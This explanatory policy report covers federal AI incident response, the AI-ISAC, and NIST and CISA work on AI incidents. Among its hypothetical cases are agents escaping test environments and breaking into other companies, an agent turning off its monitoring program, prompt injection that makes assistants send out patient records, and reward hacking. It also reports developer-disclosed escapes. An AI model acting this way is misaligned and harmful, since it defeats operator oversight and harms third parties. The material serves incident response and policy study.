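# Federal AI incident response and the proposed AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC)

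## What are cyber incident response and information sharing centers?

Cyber incident response means preparing for, detecting, analyzing, containing, recovering from and learning from harmful events in computer systems. In the United States, system owners are responsible for most of this work. Federal agencies investigate, give technical help and share intelligence, while companies in the same industry warn one another through membership organizations called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to extend these arrangements to artificial intelligence and to create an ISAC for AI security threats, the AI-ISAC.

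Several federal bodies share the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps the owners of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) brings federal agencies together with companies and other outside partners to plan for and respond to incidents. In September 2026, however, CISA was setting up a new structure for coordinating with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance that federal agencies follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and works with their developers on standards.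 The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cyber policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has also been its acting head since November 2026 (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*).

### What counts as a cyber incident

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers, "without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, adopts this definition. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. A ransomware gang breaches it by copying a company's files. Integrity means that data and software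 remain as their owner intended. An attacker violates it by tampering with a vendor's product so that customers install the altered version. Availability means that legitimate users can reach the system when they need it. A botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, prevents this by flooding a website with connection requests.

The second part of the definition does not require an outside attacker. It also counts as an incident any violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law, security policy or acceptable use rules. NIST's previous guidance, the 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, lists "improper usage" by an authorized user alongside attacks by email and over the web. This category includes an employee who installs file-sharing software and loses sensitive data as a result. However, all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker.

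### The response lifecycle

The 2012 guide is Revision 2 of NIST Special Publication 800-61, and its four-phase cycle is the one that most responders learned.

To prepare for incidents, an organization writes a plan, names an incident manager, trains staff and collects logs from its machines in one place. It records normal activity so that departures from it stand out. It also sets up a way for responders to talk outside the ordinary network, because an intruder may be reading the organization's email.

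During detection and analysis, a large organization may see millions of possible signs of an incident in a day, so software filters them and analysts examine the rest. The analysts determine whether an incident has happened and how far it has spread. They then rank it by its effect on the organization's work, its effect on information, and the time and resources that recovery will take.

Containment, eradication and recovery come next, and NIST treats them as one phase. To contain an incident, responders disconnect a machine, disable an account or block a network route. They must judge when to act, because acting early limits the damage but can also alert the intruder and destroy evidence. Eradication means deleting malicious software, closing the accounts the intruder used and repairing the flaw that let the intruder in. In recovery, administrators restore systems from clean backups and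 watch for the intruder's return. Responders often find more affected machines during this phase and go back to analysis.

During post-incident activity, responders meet to discuss what went well and badly, decide how long to keep the evidence, and list the repairs needed. Those repairs become part of the preparation for the next incident.

In April 2025 Nelson and colleagues replaced this guide with Revision 3 because the old cycle suited a time when incidents were rare, narrow and usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying lessons. Revision 3 spreads incident response over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Preparation became Govern, Identify and Protect, which cover all security risk management. Detection and analysis became Detect, and the third phase became Respond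 and Recover. Improvement, a category within Identify, replaced the final post-incident phase and takes in lessons from every function at any time.

Revision 3 also contains far less instruction on how to handle an incident, because Nelson and colleagues judged that techniques change too fast and differ too much between organizations for one fixed document. Organizations can use whichever lifecycle suits them, and the four phases are still widely used.

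### CISA's playbooks for civilian agencies

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) still uses the four phases. President Biden had ordered a standard set of procedures for civilian agencies in Executive Order 14028, and CISA produced two playbooks, one for incidents and one for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The incident playbook turns each phase of Revision 2 into tasks with a checklist. In the preparation phase, for example, an agency with advanced defenses might plant fake accounts and data on its network. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them, so any contact signals an intruder.

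The playbook covers fewer incidents than the statute. It applies to "confirmed malicious cyber activity" when the agency has declared a major incident or cannot yet rule one out. CISA explicitly excluded spills of classified information and other incidents that appear to "result from unintentional behavior only."

Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since April 2017, a civilian agency must notify CISA within one hour after its security team identifies a potential compromise of confidentiality, integrity or availability, whatever the cause. CISA then has an hour to send back a tracking number and a risk rating. If the incident meets the Office of Management and Budget's definition of "major," the agency must also tell Congress within seven days.

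### Who does what in a major incident

The division of labor for incidents of national importance dates to Presidential Policy Directive 41, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which President Obama signed in July of that year. The directive covers both government and private victims. It has special rules for a "significant cyber incident," one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

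Suppose that intruders disable the control systems of a large water utility. Three lines of work start at the same time:

- **Threat response** concerns the intruders. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI, whose agents collect evidence, work out who was responsible, look for other victims and try to disrupt the operation.
- **Asset response** concerns the damaged systems. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, today through CISA, whose staff help the utility to protect its equipment and find out which other utilities have the same weakness.
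- **Intelligence support** concerns the wider picture. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it, gathering what the agencies know about the threat and identifying what they do not.

The utility itself handles its customers, its legal duties and restoring service. Federal agencies normally stay out of this work when the victim is private, and they generally let the victim decide when to tell other companies and the public.

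The Cyber Response Group, run from the White House, sets policy for the federal response to cyber incidents. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group forms to coordinate operations for a particular incident. White House bodies can call for one, as can any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group. One must form when a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the nation. The coordination group cannot command agencies, which keep control of their own people and equipment.

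How much of this machinery starts up depends on a severity scale with six levels.

| Level | Color | Expected effect on the country | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | None, or the report is unconfirmed | Ordinary handling |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | Yellow | Possible | The national response plan starts to apply |
| 3 | Orange | Likely and demonstrable | The incident is "significant"; a coordination group may form |
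| 4 | Red | Likely and serious | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential services, the government's stability or American lives | As for level 3 |

The levels describe an incident's consequences rather than its causes, but when CISA's analysts score an incident, they also consider who the actor is, where in the network the activity took place and how hard recovery will be.

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out the details of the federal response. CISA published a draft replacement, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*, in December 2024. Under the draft, CISA can use the JCDC to bring together the companies relevant to an incident. The agencies on the Cyber Response Group decide the incident's severity by consensus, and the National Security Council settles disagreements. The draft also includes a newer power that lets the secretary of homeland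 security declare a significant incident, which opens a dedicated response fund for 120 days at a time. The plan remains voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. It covers only the effects on computer networks, and other emergency arrangements deal with physical consequences such as a water shortage.

Comments on the draft National Cyber Incident Response Plan closed on February 14, 2025, according to CISA's page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. No final version appears to have followed. After a run of technology outages in November 2026, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) still described the government's framework as the 2016 plan and the unfinished draft.

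### Information sharing and analysis centers

An attacker who succeeds against one bank will usually try the same method on the next, so a warning from the first victim is valuable to its competitors. In May 1998, President Clinton tried to make such warnings routine with Presidential Decision Directive 63. Private companies owned most of the infrastructure the government wanted to protect, and the directive encouraged them to design and set up a center to gather, analyze and share information about threats. Industries later founded a center for each sector, starting with financial services in 1999. In February 2026, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* described these centers as data-sharing hubs for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare. The AI-ISAC was still under discussion at the time.

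Most ISACs are nonprofits funded by membership fees. The main exception was the center for state and local governments, which CISA funded for years, until September 2025. ISACs are private, and their members decide what information to share.

Much of the information these centers share is technical. The simplest items are indicators, such as an internet address or domain name that an attacker has used. Members can block these within minutes, but indicators go stale quickly because attackers change their infrastructure between campaigns and sometimes during one. The centers also share rules for recognizing known malicious software. Descriptions of how an attack group gets in, which tools it uses and how it hides stay useful the longest. CISA advises agencies to rely on these patterns where possible, although they are harder to detect automatically.

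IT-ISAC, the center for the technology industry, is typical. Its members discuss threats in a technical committee and special interest groups, and its staff send out reports that rank threats by importance. It exchanges information with other sectors' centers through the National Council of ISACs and with the government through established channels. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC reported that its members already had dedicated forums for threats involving AI.

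Companies would send a center little information if they could not control where it went next. The usual control is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender attaches to a message. RED confines the information to the individuals who receive it. AMBER lets them share it with people in their own organization and its clients who need to know, and AMBER+STRICT excludes clients. GREEN allows circulation in the wider security community but not in public. CLEAR sets no limit, and CISA's draft national plan carries that label. A bank that has found an intruder might mark its full report RED and the attacker's internet addresses GREEN, so that others can block the addresses without learning whose network the attacker entered. The protocol is a convention, not a law, but a member who ignores a label risks exclusion and the loss of other members' trust.

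### Loss of control and agent escapes

All of these arrangements developed to deal with people attacking computers. An AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by running commands or using websites and other software, can also act in ways that nobody instructed. The most serious outcome is loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes its definition of the term from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Under that definition, one or more general-purpose AI systems are running beyond the control of any person or organization, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible."

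An agent escape is less serious than a loss of control. An agent escapes when it leaves the environment or exceeds the permissions set by its operator, the organization that runs the system and is supposed to direct it. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and reaches the internet has escaped even if engineers shut it down ten minutes later. The escape becomes a loss of control only if nobody can stop the agent, or if stopping it would take something as drastic as switching off data centers or parts of the communications network.

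Gruetzemacher chose the strict definition to limit the term to catastrophes, but acknowledges that other researchers define it more broadly. The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" also matters for planning. If regaining control is extremely costly, responders can still contain the event and recover from it, and Gruetzemacher's steps for doing so closely follow the four phases of Revision 2. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only protection is to harden systems beforehand.

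## What did the July 2025 AI Action Plan tell agencies to do about AI incidents?

CISA already had a procedure for companies to report attacks on AI systems when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The procedure was in the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA released on January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. CISA said that about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries had helped shape the playbook in two practice exercises, and it promised to update the playbook regularly.

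CISA's playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system "enabled and/or created by" it, or information stored on these systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) reused this definition for a NIST workshop. CISA adapted the wording from the first half of the general federal definition and left out the second half, which covers policy violations. Under the playbook, it is therefore an incident if a thief copies a company's model, but not if an employee merely uses the model for purposes that company rules forbid.

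Reporting to CISA is voluntary. The agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist for companies, but CISA accepts incomplete reports. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document that a hospital's AI assistant reads, a technique called prompt injection, and the assistant starts sending patient records to strangers. The hospital would first report how it noticed the problem, how confident it is that the activity was malicious, and any internet addresses the attacker used.

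Other checklist items are specific to AI. CISA asks for the model's name and version, anything known about its training data, any agent or third-party platform in use, and the external systems the model may have been able to reach directly. It also asks for the hidden instructions and the model's response, which show how the attack worked. Under mitigations, the hospital might report rolling the assistant back to an earlier version. Another group of questions covers the attacker's identity, tools and efforts to remove traces.

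The hospital can email its report to the JCDC or use CISA's encrypted web form. CISA's analysts triage the report, check it, combine it with other information and remove identifying details. They share the useful parts with companies, federal and state agencies or foreign partners, as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. As the situation develops, CISA can also notify other victims, share ways to detect the attack, or work with its partners to disrupt the attacker's infrastructure.

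CISA excluded fairness, ethics and "AI safety topics" from the playbook. By AI safety topics it meant risks to human life, health, property or the environment, which it told companies to handle through their own procedures. The playbook may therefore cover only part of an event. If attackers tampered with an AI system that controls a chemical plant, a JCDC report would cover the tampering but not the danger to the workers. If the same system released chemicals because of a design fault rather than an attack, the playbook probably would not apply. The questions about the attacker would be hard to answer if an AI agent had broken the rules on its own, although investigators would still want to know which systems it could reach.

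### The plan's six tasks

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan has more than 90 policy goals, according to *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the think tank R Street. Six of them deal directly with AI incidents or with warnings about AI threats and vulnerabilities. Three are under the heading "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity," and three are under "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response." The table follows the wording in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the plan.

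| Task | Lead | Partners | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the AI-ISAC | Department of Homeland Security | CAISI; Office of the National Cyber Director | "Establish" |
| Guide companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Department of Homeland Security | None named | "Issue and maintain" |
| Share AI vulnerabilities known to federal agencies with companies | None named | None named | "Ensure" |
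| Include AI in response teams' standards, frameworks, practices and equipment | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity industries | "Partner" |
| Revise CISA's response playbooks | None named | None named for the revision itself | "Modify" |
| Promote responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | Defense Department; Department of Homeland Security; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Office of Science and Technology Policy; National Security Council; Office of Management and Budget; Office of the National Cyber Director | "Encourage" |

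Most existing ISACs grew out of a single industry, but the administration put a government department in charge of creating the AI-ISAC. The center is meant to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors. The administration did not specify who would join, who would pay, or whether the department or the members would run the center.

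An "AI-security threat" could be an attack on an AI system or an attack that uses one, and the introduction to this part of the plan covers both. It predicts that AI will become more useful to attackers and defenders. It also warns that when companies use AI in infrastructure, they expose the AI to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and to adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model err. The plan tells the Department of Homeland Security to give companies guidance on repairing weaknesses and responding to threats, and to keep that guidance current.

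The plan gives agencies two tasks on AI vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. First, federal agencies are to share known AI vulnerabilities with companies "as appropriate," through existing channels. CISA already runs one such channel, a coordinated disclosure process in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately so the vendor can fix it before the details become public. Second, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence are to encourage sharing as they carry out Executive Order 14306, a June 2025 cybersecurity order. The order had already given them until November 1, 2025 to add AI vulnerabilities to their existing processes for managing software flaws.

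The plan tells NIST to work with industry so that response teams are ready for incidents involving AI. Its one example of equipment is the fly-away kit, a portable set of computers and forensic tools that responders carry to a victim's site. An ordinary kit lets them copy disks and record network traffic. To investigate an AI agent, they might also need its prompts, a log of the tools it used and the exact version of the model, all of which a cloud provider may hold off site. The plan does not list what to add to the kits.

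The plan calls for adding "considerations for AI systems" to CISA's 2021 playbooks for civilian agencies. The revised playbooks would also require an agency's chief information security officer, who runs its cyber defense, to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official, CAISI and other officials as appropriate. These playbooks are separate from the JCDC playbook, which the plan does not mention.

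If a benefits agency's chatbot started giving applicants one another's personal details, the security chief could take it offline. The chief AI officer would be more likely to know which other programs rely on the same model, and the privacy official would be more likely to know whether the agency must notify the applicants. CAISI might know whether the model has behaved this way elsewhere. Of the six tasks, only this one would require a particular official to take a specific step in responding to an incident. Agencies are supposed to update their own playbooks to match CISA's, so they must wait for the revision.

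### What the plan leaves out

None of the six tasks has its own funding or deadline. The administration was somewhat more specific elsewhere in the plan, for example by pointing the Labor Department to discretionary funds for retraining workers and asking CAISI to host meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year.

The plan did not give agencies any legal power either. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the contents as "nonbinding policy goals." The president can direct executive agencies to pursue such goals, but the plan does not oblige any company to join the AI-ISAC, report an incident or hand over a model's logs. Agencies have to use powers and budgets from other sources.

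The plan also does not define an AI incident. An official writing a response framework from the text alone could not tell whether to include a stolen model, a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a criminal's use of AI to plan an attack. Ten months after the plan was published, Raunak and Cihon were still presenting "two proposed categories" of incident to workshop participants and asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient.

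The AI Action Plan does not describe an AI system acting against the organization that operates it, though two passages come fairly close. A section on research says that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. It proposes a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness. A section on national security calls for CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for "backdoors and other malicious behavior." The research program is meant to produce scientific advances, and CAISI's evaluations concern foreign products that may be dangerous to the Americans who adopt them. The plan does not connect either one to incident response.

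The Action Plan can also be read more broadly. It introduces the incident-response tasks by calling for planning to minimize the effects on critical services or infrastructure "if systems fail," a phrase that is not limited to any particular cause. If an AI agent disabled a power company's controls against its instructions, most people would say that the system had failed, and customers would lose power whether or not an attacker was involved. The plan also calls for agencies to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine," and the federal definition of an incident already includes violations of security policy that involve no attacker.

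NIST's later work fits the broader reading. Raunak and Cihon quoted the "if systems fail" passage at the start of their slides and then announced a workstream on AI misuse and malfunction, separate from the one on attacks. Their examples of malfunction included reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its developers intended.

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which addresses "SI control incidents." In these incidents an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. SI stands for "super intelligence," the term the government now prefers to AI. CAISI has changed its name to match, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

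Under the broad reading, agencies could prepare for agent escapes, but the plan only weakly instructed them to do so. The passage is about critical services and infrastructure, so an agent that broke into a small software company would probably fall outside it. None of the six tasks assigns anyone to plan for an agent that resists its operator. The October practices came 15 months after the plan. They followed a summer in which several leading developers disclosed escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

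### What agencies had done by December 2026

Agencies have produced a fair amount of guidance for companies. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced advice on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In its version, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organizations consider handling repetitive tasks in other ways that may carry less risk than an agent.

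At the end of November CISA followed with an alert about attackers who use AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. CISA found that the tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets without changing their methods or the weaknesses they exploit, so its advice was mostly familiar: install security updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account as few permissions as possible. The alert is useful for defending against attacks carried out with AI, but it has little to do with vulnerabilities in AI systems.

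The October practices come closest to the response framework the administration wanted from NIST. They are voluntary and are meant mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The ten practices follow NIST's existing incident guidance through preparation, detection, response and recovery, then add a reporting stage. During preparation, for instance, a developer should restrict an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, build a way to stop the agent quickly, and hold drills. The agencies also asked developers to set their own criteria for scoring incident severity, and listed severity scores among the areas for future work.

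CISA does not appear to have revised its response playbooks for AI. The edition it offers is dated November 2021 and does not require consulting chief AI officers or CAISI. Civilian agencies that want to add AI to their own playbooks therefore have no federal model to follow. Adding technical advice about AI would not be enough, because the incident playbook covers only malicious activity, and an AI agent may exceed its permissions without a malicious person behind it. CISA would also have to widen the playbook's scope.

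A staff shortage may have contributed to the delay. Constantin (2026), in *The US agency that defends federal networks*, reported in July that CISA had lost a third of its workforce and that it had to write its own incident playbook during a live incident, after a contractor exposed government credentials on the code-hosting site GitHub. That episode concerned CISA's internal procedures, so it is only indirect evidence about the AI revision.

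The government has built a larger system for handling vulnerabilities than the plan called for, but mostly for a different purpose. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the secretary of homeland security, through CISA's director, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer (Federal Register, 2026). The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants do not interfere with one another's work, confirms that the flaws are real, and decides which to fix first. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Its members also include the national cyber director and the heads of the Treasury, the Defense Department and the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

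According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the government acted because AI models had become remarkably good at finding and exploiting flaws, and defenders wanted to use the same models to repair software before attackers reached it. Gold Eagle therefore deals with flaws in software generally, many of which AI will have found, while the Action Plan's two tasks concern flaws in AI systems. These categories overlap because AI systems run on ordinary software, but some weaknesses are in the models themselves and are harder to fix. The vendor of a water utility's control software can fix a programming error by issuing a patch for every customer to install. But if researchers discover a prompt that makes a popular model ignore its safety instructions, the developer may have to retrain the model or filter what users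 send it, and until then every business that built a product on the model is exposed.

Companies can still report weaknesses of this kind to CISA under the January 2025 playbook. The Action Plan also called for consolidated sharing of information from federal agencies to companies, but no agency appears to have set this up for flaws in AI models.

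## What counts as an AI incident?

The Trump administration told agencies to prepare for AI incidents without defining the term, so NIST and CISA have had to define it. Their definitions affect who learns of an event. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug. If the hospital treats this as a security incident, its cyber defense team will look for an intruder and may notify CISA. But it could also treat the error as a product fault and call the chatbot's vendor and its own patient safety staff, in which case CISA may never learn of it.

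The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a nonprofit supported by AI developers, distinguishes three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing goes on continuously among companies, researchers and governments, whether or not anything has happened. Incident response starts once somebody has identified an incident. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a "qualifying" incident has occurred, usually within a fixed time. Reporting needs the most exact definition of an incident, because a company has to know whether the reporting period has begun. FMF also warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A company that feared this would probably share less.

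### The two categories NIST proposed

On May 14, 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. In its invitation, NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk." Raunak and Cihon opened the day by proposing a category for each role.

The category "AI under attack" covers incidents in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. The working definition comes from CISA's JCDC playbook. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, stealing a model, tampering with its software or chips before delivery, and breaking into the cloud servers it runs on. Another example is membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

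The working definition for the category "misuse or malfunction" is an incident in which "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm," apart from any compromise of the system's own security. Raunak and Cihon called these AI-induced incidents and said the definition might be limited to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Their examples of misuse include a person getting a model's help to make a bioweapon and a government running hacking operations through many accounts with an AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include invented facts, chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, and breakdowns of AI in critical infrastructure.

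NIST planned a workstream for each category. One would update existing cyber incident guidance to cover attacks on AI, and the other would make recommendations on misuse and malfunction, concentrating on national security and public safety. If a chatbot gave one customer bad tax advice, the error would fit the definition of a malfunction but would probably be too minor for the second workstream.

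McGregor (2026) instead sorts AI incidents into three groups: security incidents, in which the AI is the target; misuse, in which someone intends harm; and accidents. His workshop talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, drew on lessons from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog he directs. He observed that companies readily work together on security, but that cooperating on accidents is politically harder because safety records also bear on product liability. A company unsure what went wrong therefore has some reason to call it an attack rather than a malfunction.

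*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts cases from the same database by human intent. It groups misuse and attacks on AI systems together as intentional harm, whereas NIST separates them. Intent matters to a prosecutor, but NIST's division is more useful to someone who has to stop the damage, because it shows whether to start by securing the AI system or by restraining it.

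### What NIST has published since the workshop

NIST released its report on the workshop in November. The report covers harms from misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions," according to the announcement, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The May definition did not mention unintended actions, and the phrase describes an agent escape better than "malfunction" does, since an agent that escapes may be working very well. NIST still listed updating its main incident guide, SP 800-61, as future work. It also planned to explore new resources for model developers and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

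A week later NIST issued a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the kind of model, the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft should help two companies describe the same attack in the same words, and it covers ways to limit the damage. It is a reference for people who write response guides, not a response guide itself.

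The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address part of the misuse and malfunction workstream, but only for agents that act without instruction. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published general recommendations on misuse or on malfunctions such as harmful advice.

### What older AI failures looked like

One of the few counts of AI incidents by cause suggests that attacks used to be a small share. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) summarizes this 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and BNH.AI, a law firm specializing in AI. The analysis covered 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021. About 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved, and the other eight or nine were attacks. CISA's response playbook is limited to malicious activity, so a playbook like it would have been little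 use for the roughly 160 unintentional incidents.

The unintentional causes included discrimination, user error and decisions a system was not authorized to make. Another was data drift, in which a model's predictions get worse because the world has changed since its training. The intentional causes were all attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning and copying a model by querying it repeatedly.

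In-Q-Tel drew its cases from incidents reported in the media, which probably makes attacks look rarer than they were. People who lose a loan or a job because of a faulty algorithm may complain to a journalist, but a company whose model is stolen has good reasons to keep quiet and may not even know about the theft. News stories are also a poor guide to technical causes. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University noted that existing records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved.

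The sample also ends in 2021, before ChatGPT's release and before companies gave AI agents broad access to their computers. An undated count in the AI Incident Database lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones (about 42%) and 12 others. Much of the difference may come from how incidents are coded. The database records whether the outcome was expected, so a fraud using a faked video can count as intentional even though nobody attacked an AI system.

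Neither percentage measures how often AI systems cause incidents. Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 362 documented incidents in 2025, according to the security consultancy RockCyber. That is more than twice In-Q-Tel's whole sample, but people were also using far more AI by then. McGregor gave the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while driving more miles. To calculate a comparable rate for agents, researchers would need to know how many incidents agents cause, how many agents are running, and for how long. The 95% figure describes past incidents involving older AI systems, and a security team cannot use it to predict how likely its next incident is to involve an attacker.

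### Sorting five cases

The table applies the May categories to five hypothetical events.

| Event | Category | Who would probably respond first |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant follows them and sends out customer records | AI under attack | The company's security team |
| A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training | AI under attack, and also misuse if the thief does harm with the model | The developer's security team |
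| A chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice | Malfunction | The developer's product safety staff |
| A criminal uses a commercial model to hack a bank | Misuse; for the bank, an ordinary intrusion | The bank's security team |
| An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company | Malfunction at the developer; an ordinary intrusion at the victim | The victim's security team and the developer's engineers, perhaps without knowing of each other |

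NIST, NSA and CISA treat the assistant's actions after the prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way. Instructed actions might look like malfunctions at first, since the operator did not want them, and responders often cannot tell the two apart until they have read the model's inputs. They may have to start work under one category and switch to the other.

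Whether the criminal's misuse counts as an incident depends partly on the model's safeguards. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security incident when the provider meant the model to refuse the request, because the criminal has then defeated a security control. If the criminal downloaded a model without safeguards, there was no control to defeat. The bank has much the same work to do either way. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked what guidance suits incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. Existing guidance may be enough for most of them, since the bank still has to close accounts, repair flaws and restore its systems.

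The agent escape is the hardest to classify because it looks like a different kind of event to each company. The developer sees an agent that did something its operator had not asked for, with no attack involved, and its engineers can look for the reason in the agent's prompts and tool logs. The victim sees an unknown party exploiting a flaw or logging in with stolen passwords. Its network records may not show that the intruder is software, let alone that no human sent it, so the victim would reasonably assume the intruder is a criminal and call the FBI.

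NIST, NSA and CISA recognize this overlap in a footnote to the October practices, which explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. A control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident at another company, but it can also happen without one, for example when an agent makes an unauthorized payment or moves machinery. For the victim of an escape, the incident counts as "AI under attack" only if the agent compromises an AI system, as it might at a company that hosts models.

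NIST's two workstreams therefore each cover part of an escape, and possibly neither was written for the victim. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in that the October practices are meant mainly for organizations that train and test agents. The practices do ask those organizations to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but a victim can use such a channel only after working out whose agent broke in.

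### Can an agent have "lawful authority"?

CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers only danger that arises "without lawful authority." An AI agent has no legal authority of its own, so any authority must come from a person or organization entitled to grant it. A developer cannot authorize anyone to enter another company's network, so an agent that escapes into one is there without lawful authority, whatever permissions the developer gave it.

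An agent's authority inside the developer's own systems is harder to determine. Suppose a developer gives an agent administrator rights on a test server so that it can install software, and the agent turns off a monitoring program that is slowing its work. The agent used a valid account that had permission to do this. On a narrow reading, the developer authorized anything the account could do, so the agent acted with authority and CISA's definition does not apply. On a broader reading, the developer granted those rights for installing software, and the agent had no authority to use them for anything else.

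The broader reading is closer to how organizations already treat improper usage by their own staff, but it works only if someone can show what the permission was for. A developer that told its agent to finish the job by any means necessary would have a weak case.

The general federal definition largely avoids the problem because it also counts violations of security policy, which the AI definition omits. The malfunction category that Raunak and Cihon proposed would cover the disabled monitor only if harm followed.

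In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA dropped the question of authority. Their test for an SI control incident is whether the agent acted without instruction, and it covers the operator's "implicit" policies and controls as well as the explicit ones. An agent that turns off its monitor would meet this test even if it had valid permissions and nobody had thought to forbid the action. The word "implicit" leaves room for argument. After an embarrassing event, a developer could say that it never minded the behavior or that the action was not significant. The agencies leave much less room for such disputes by asking developers to give agents only the access they need and to state the limits of each task clearly, for example by instructing the agent to leave its monitor running.

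### Near misses

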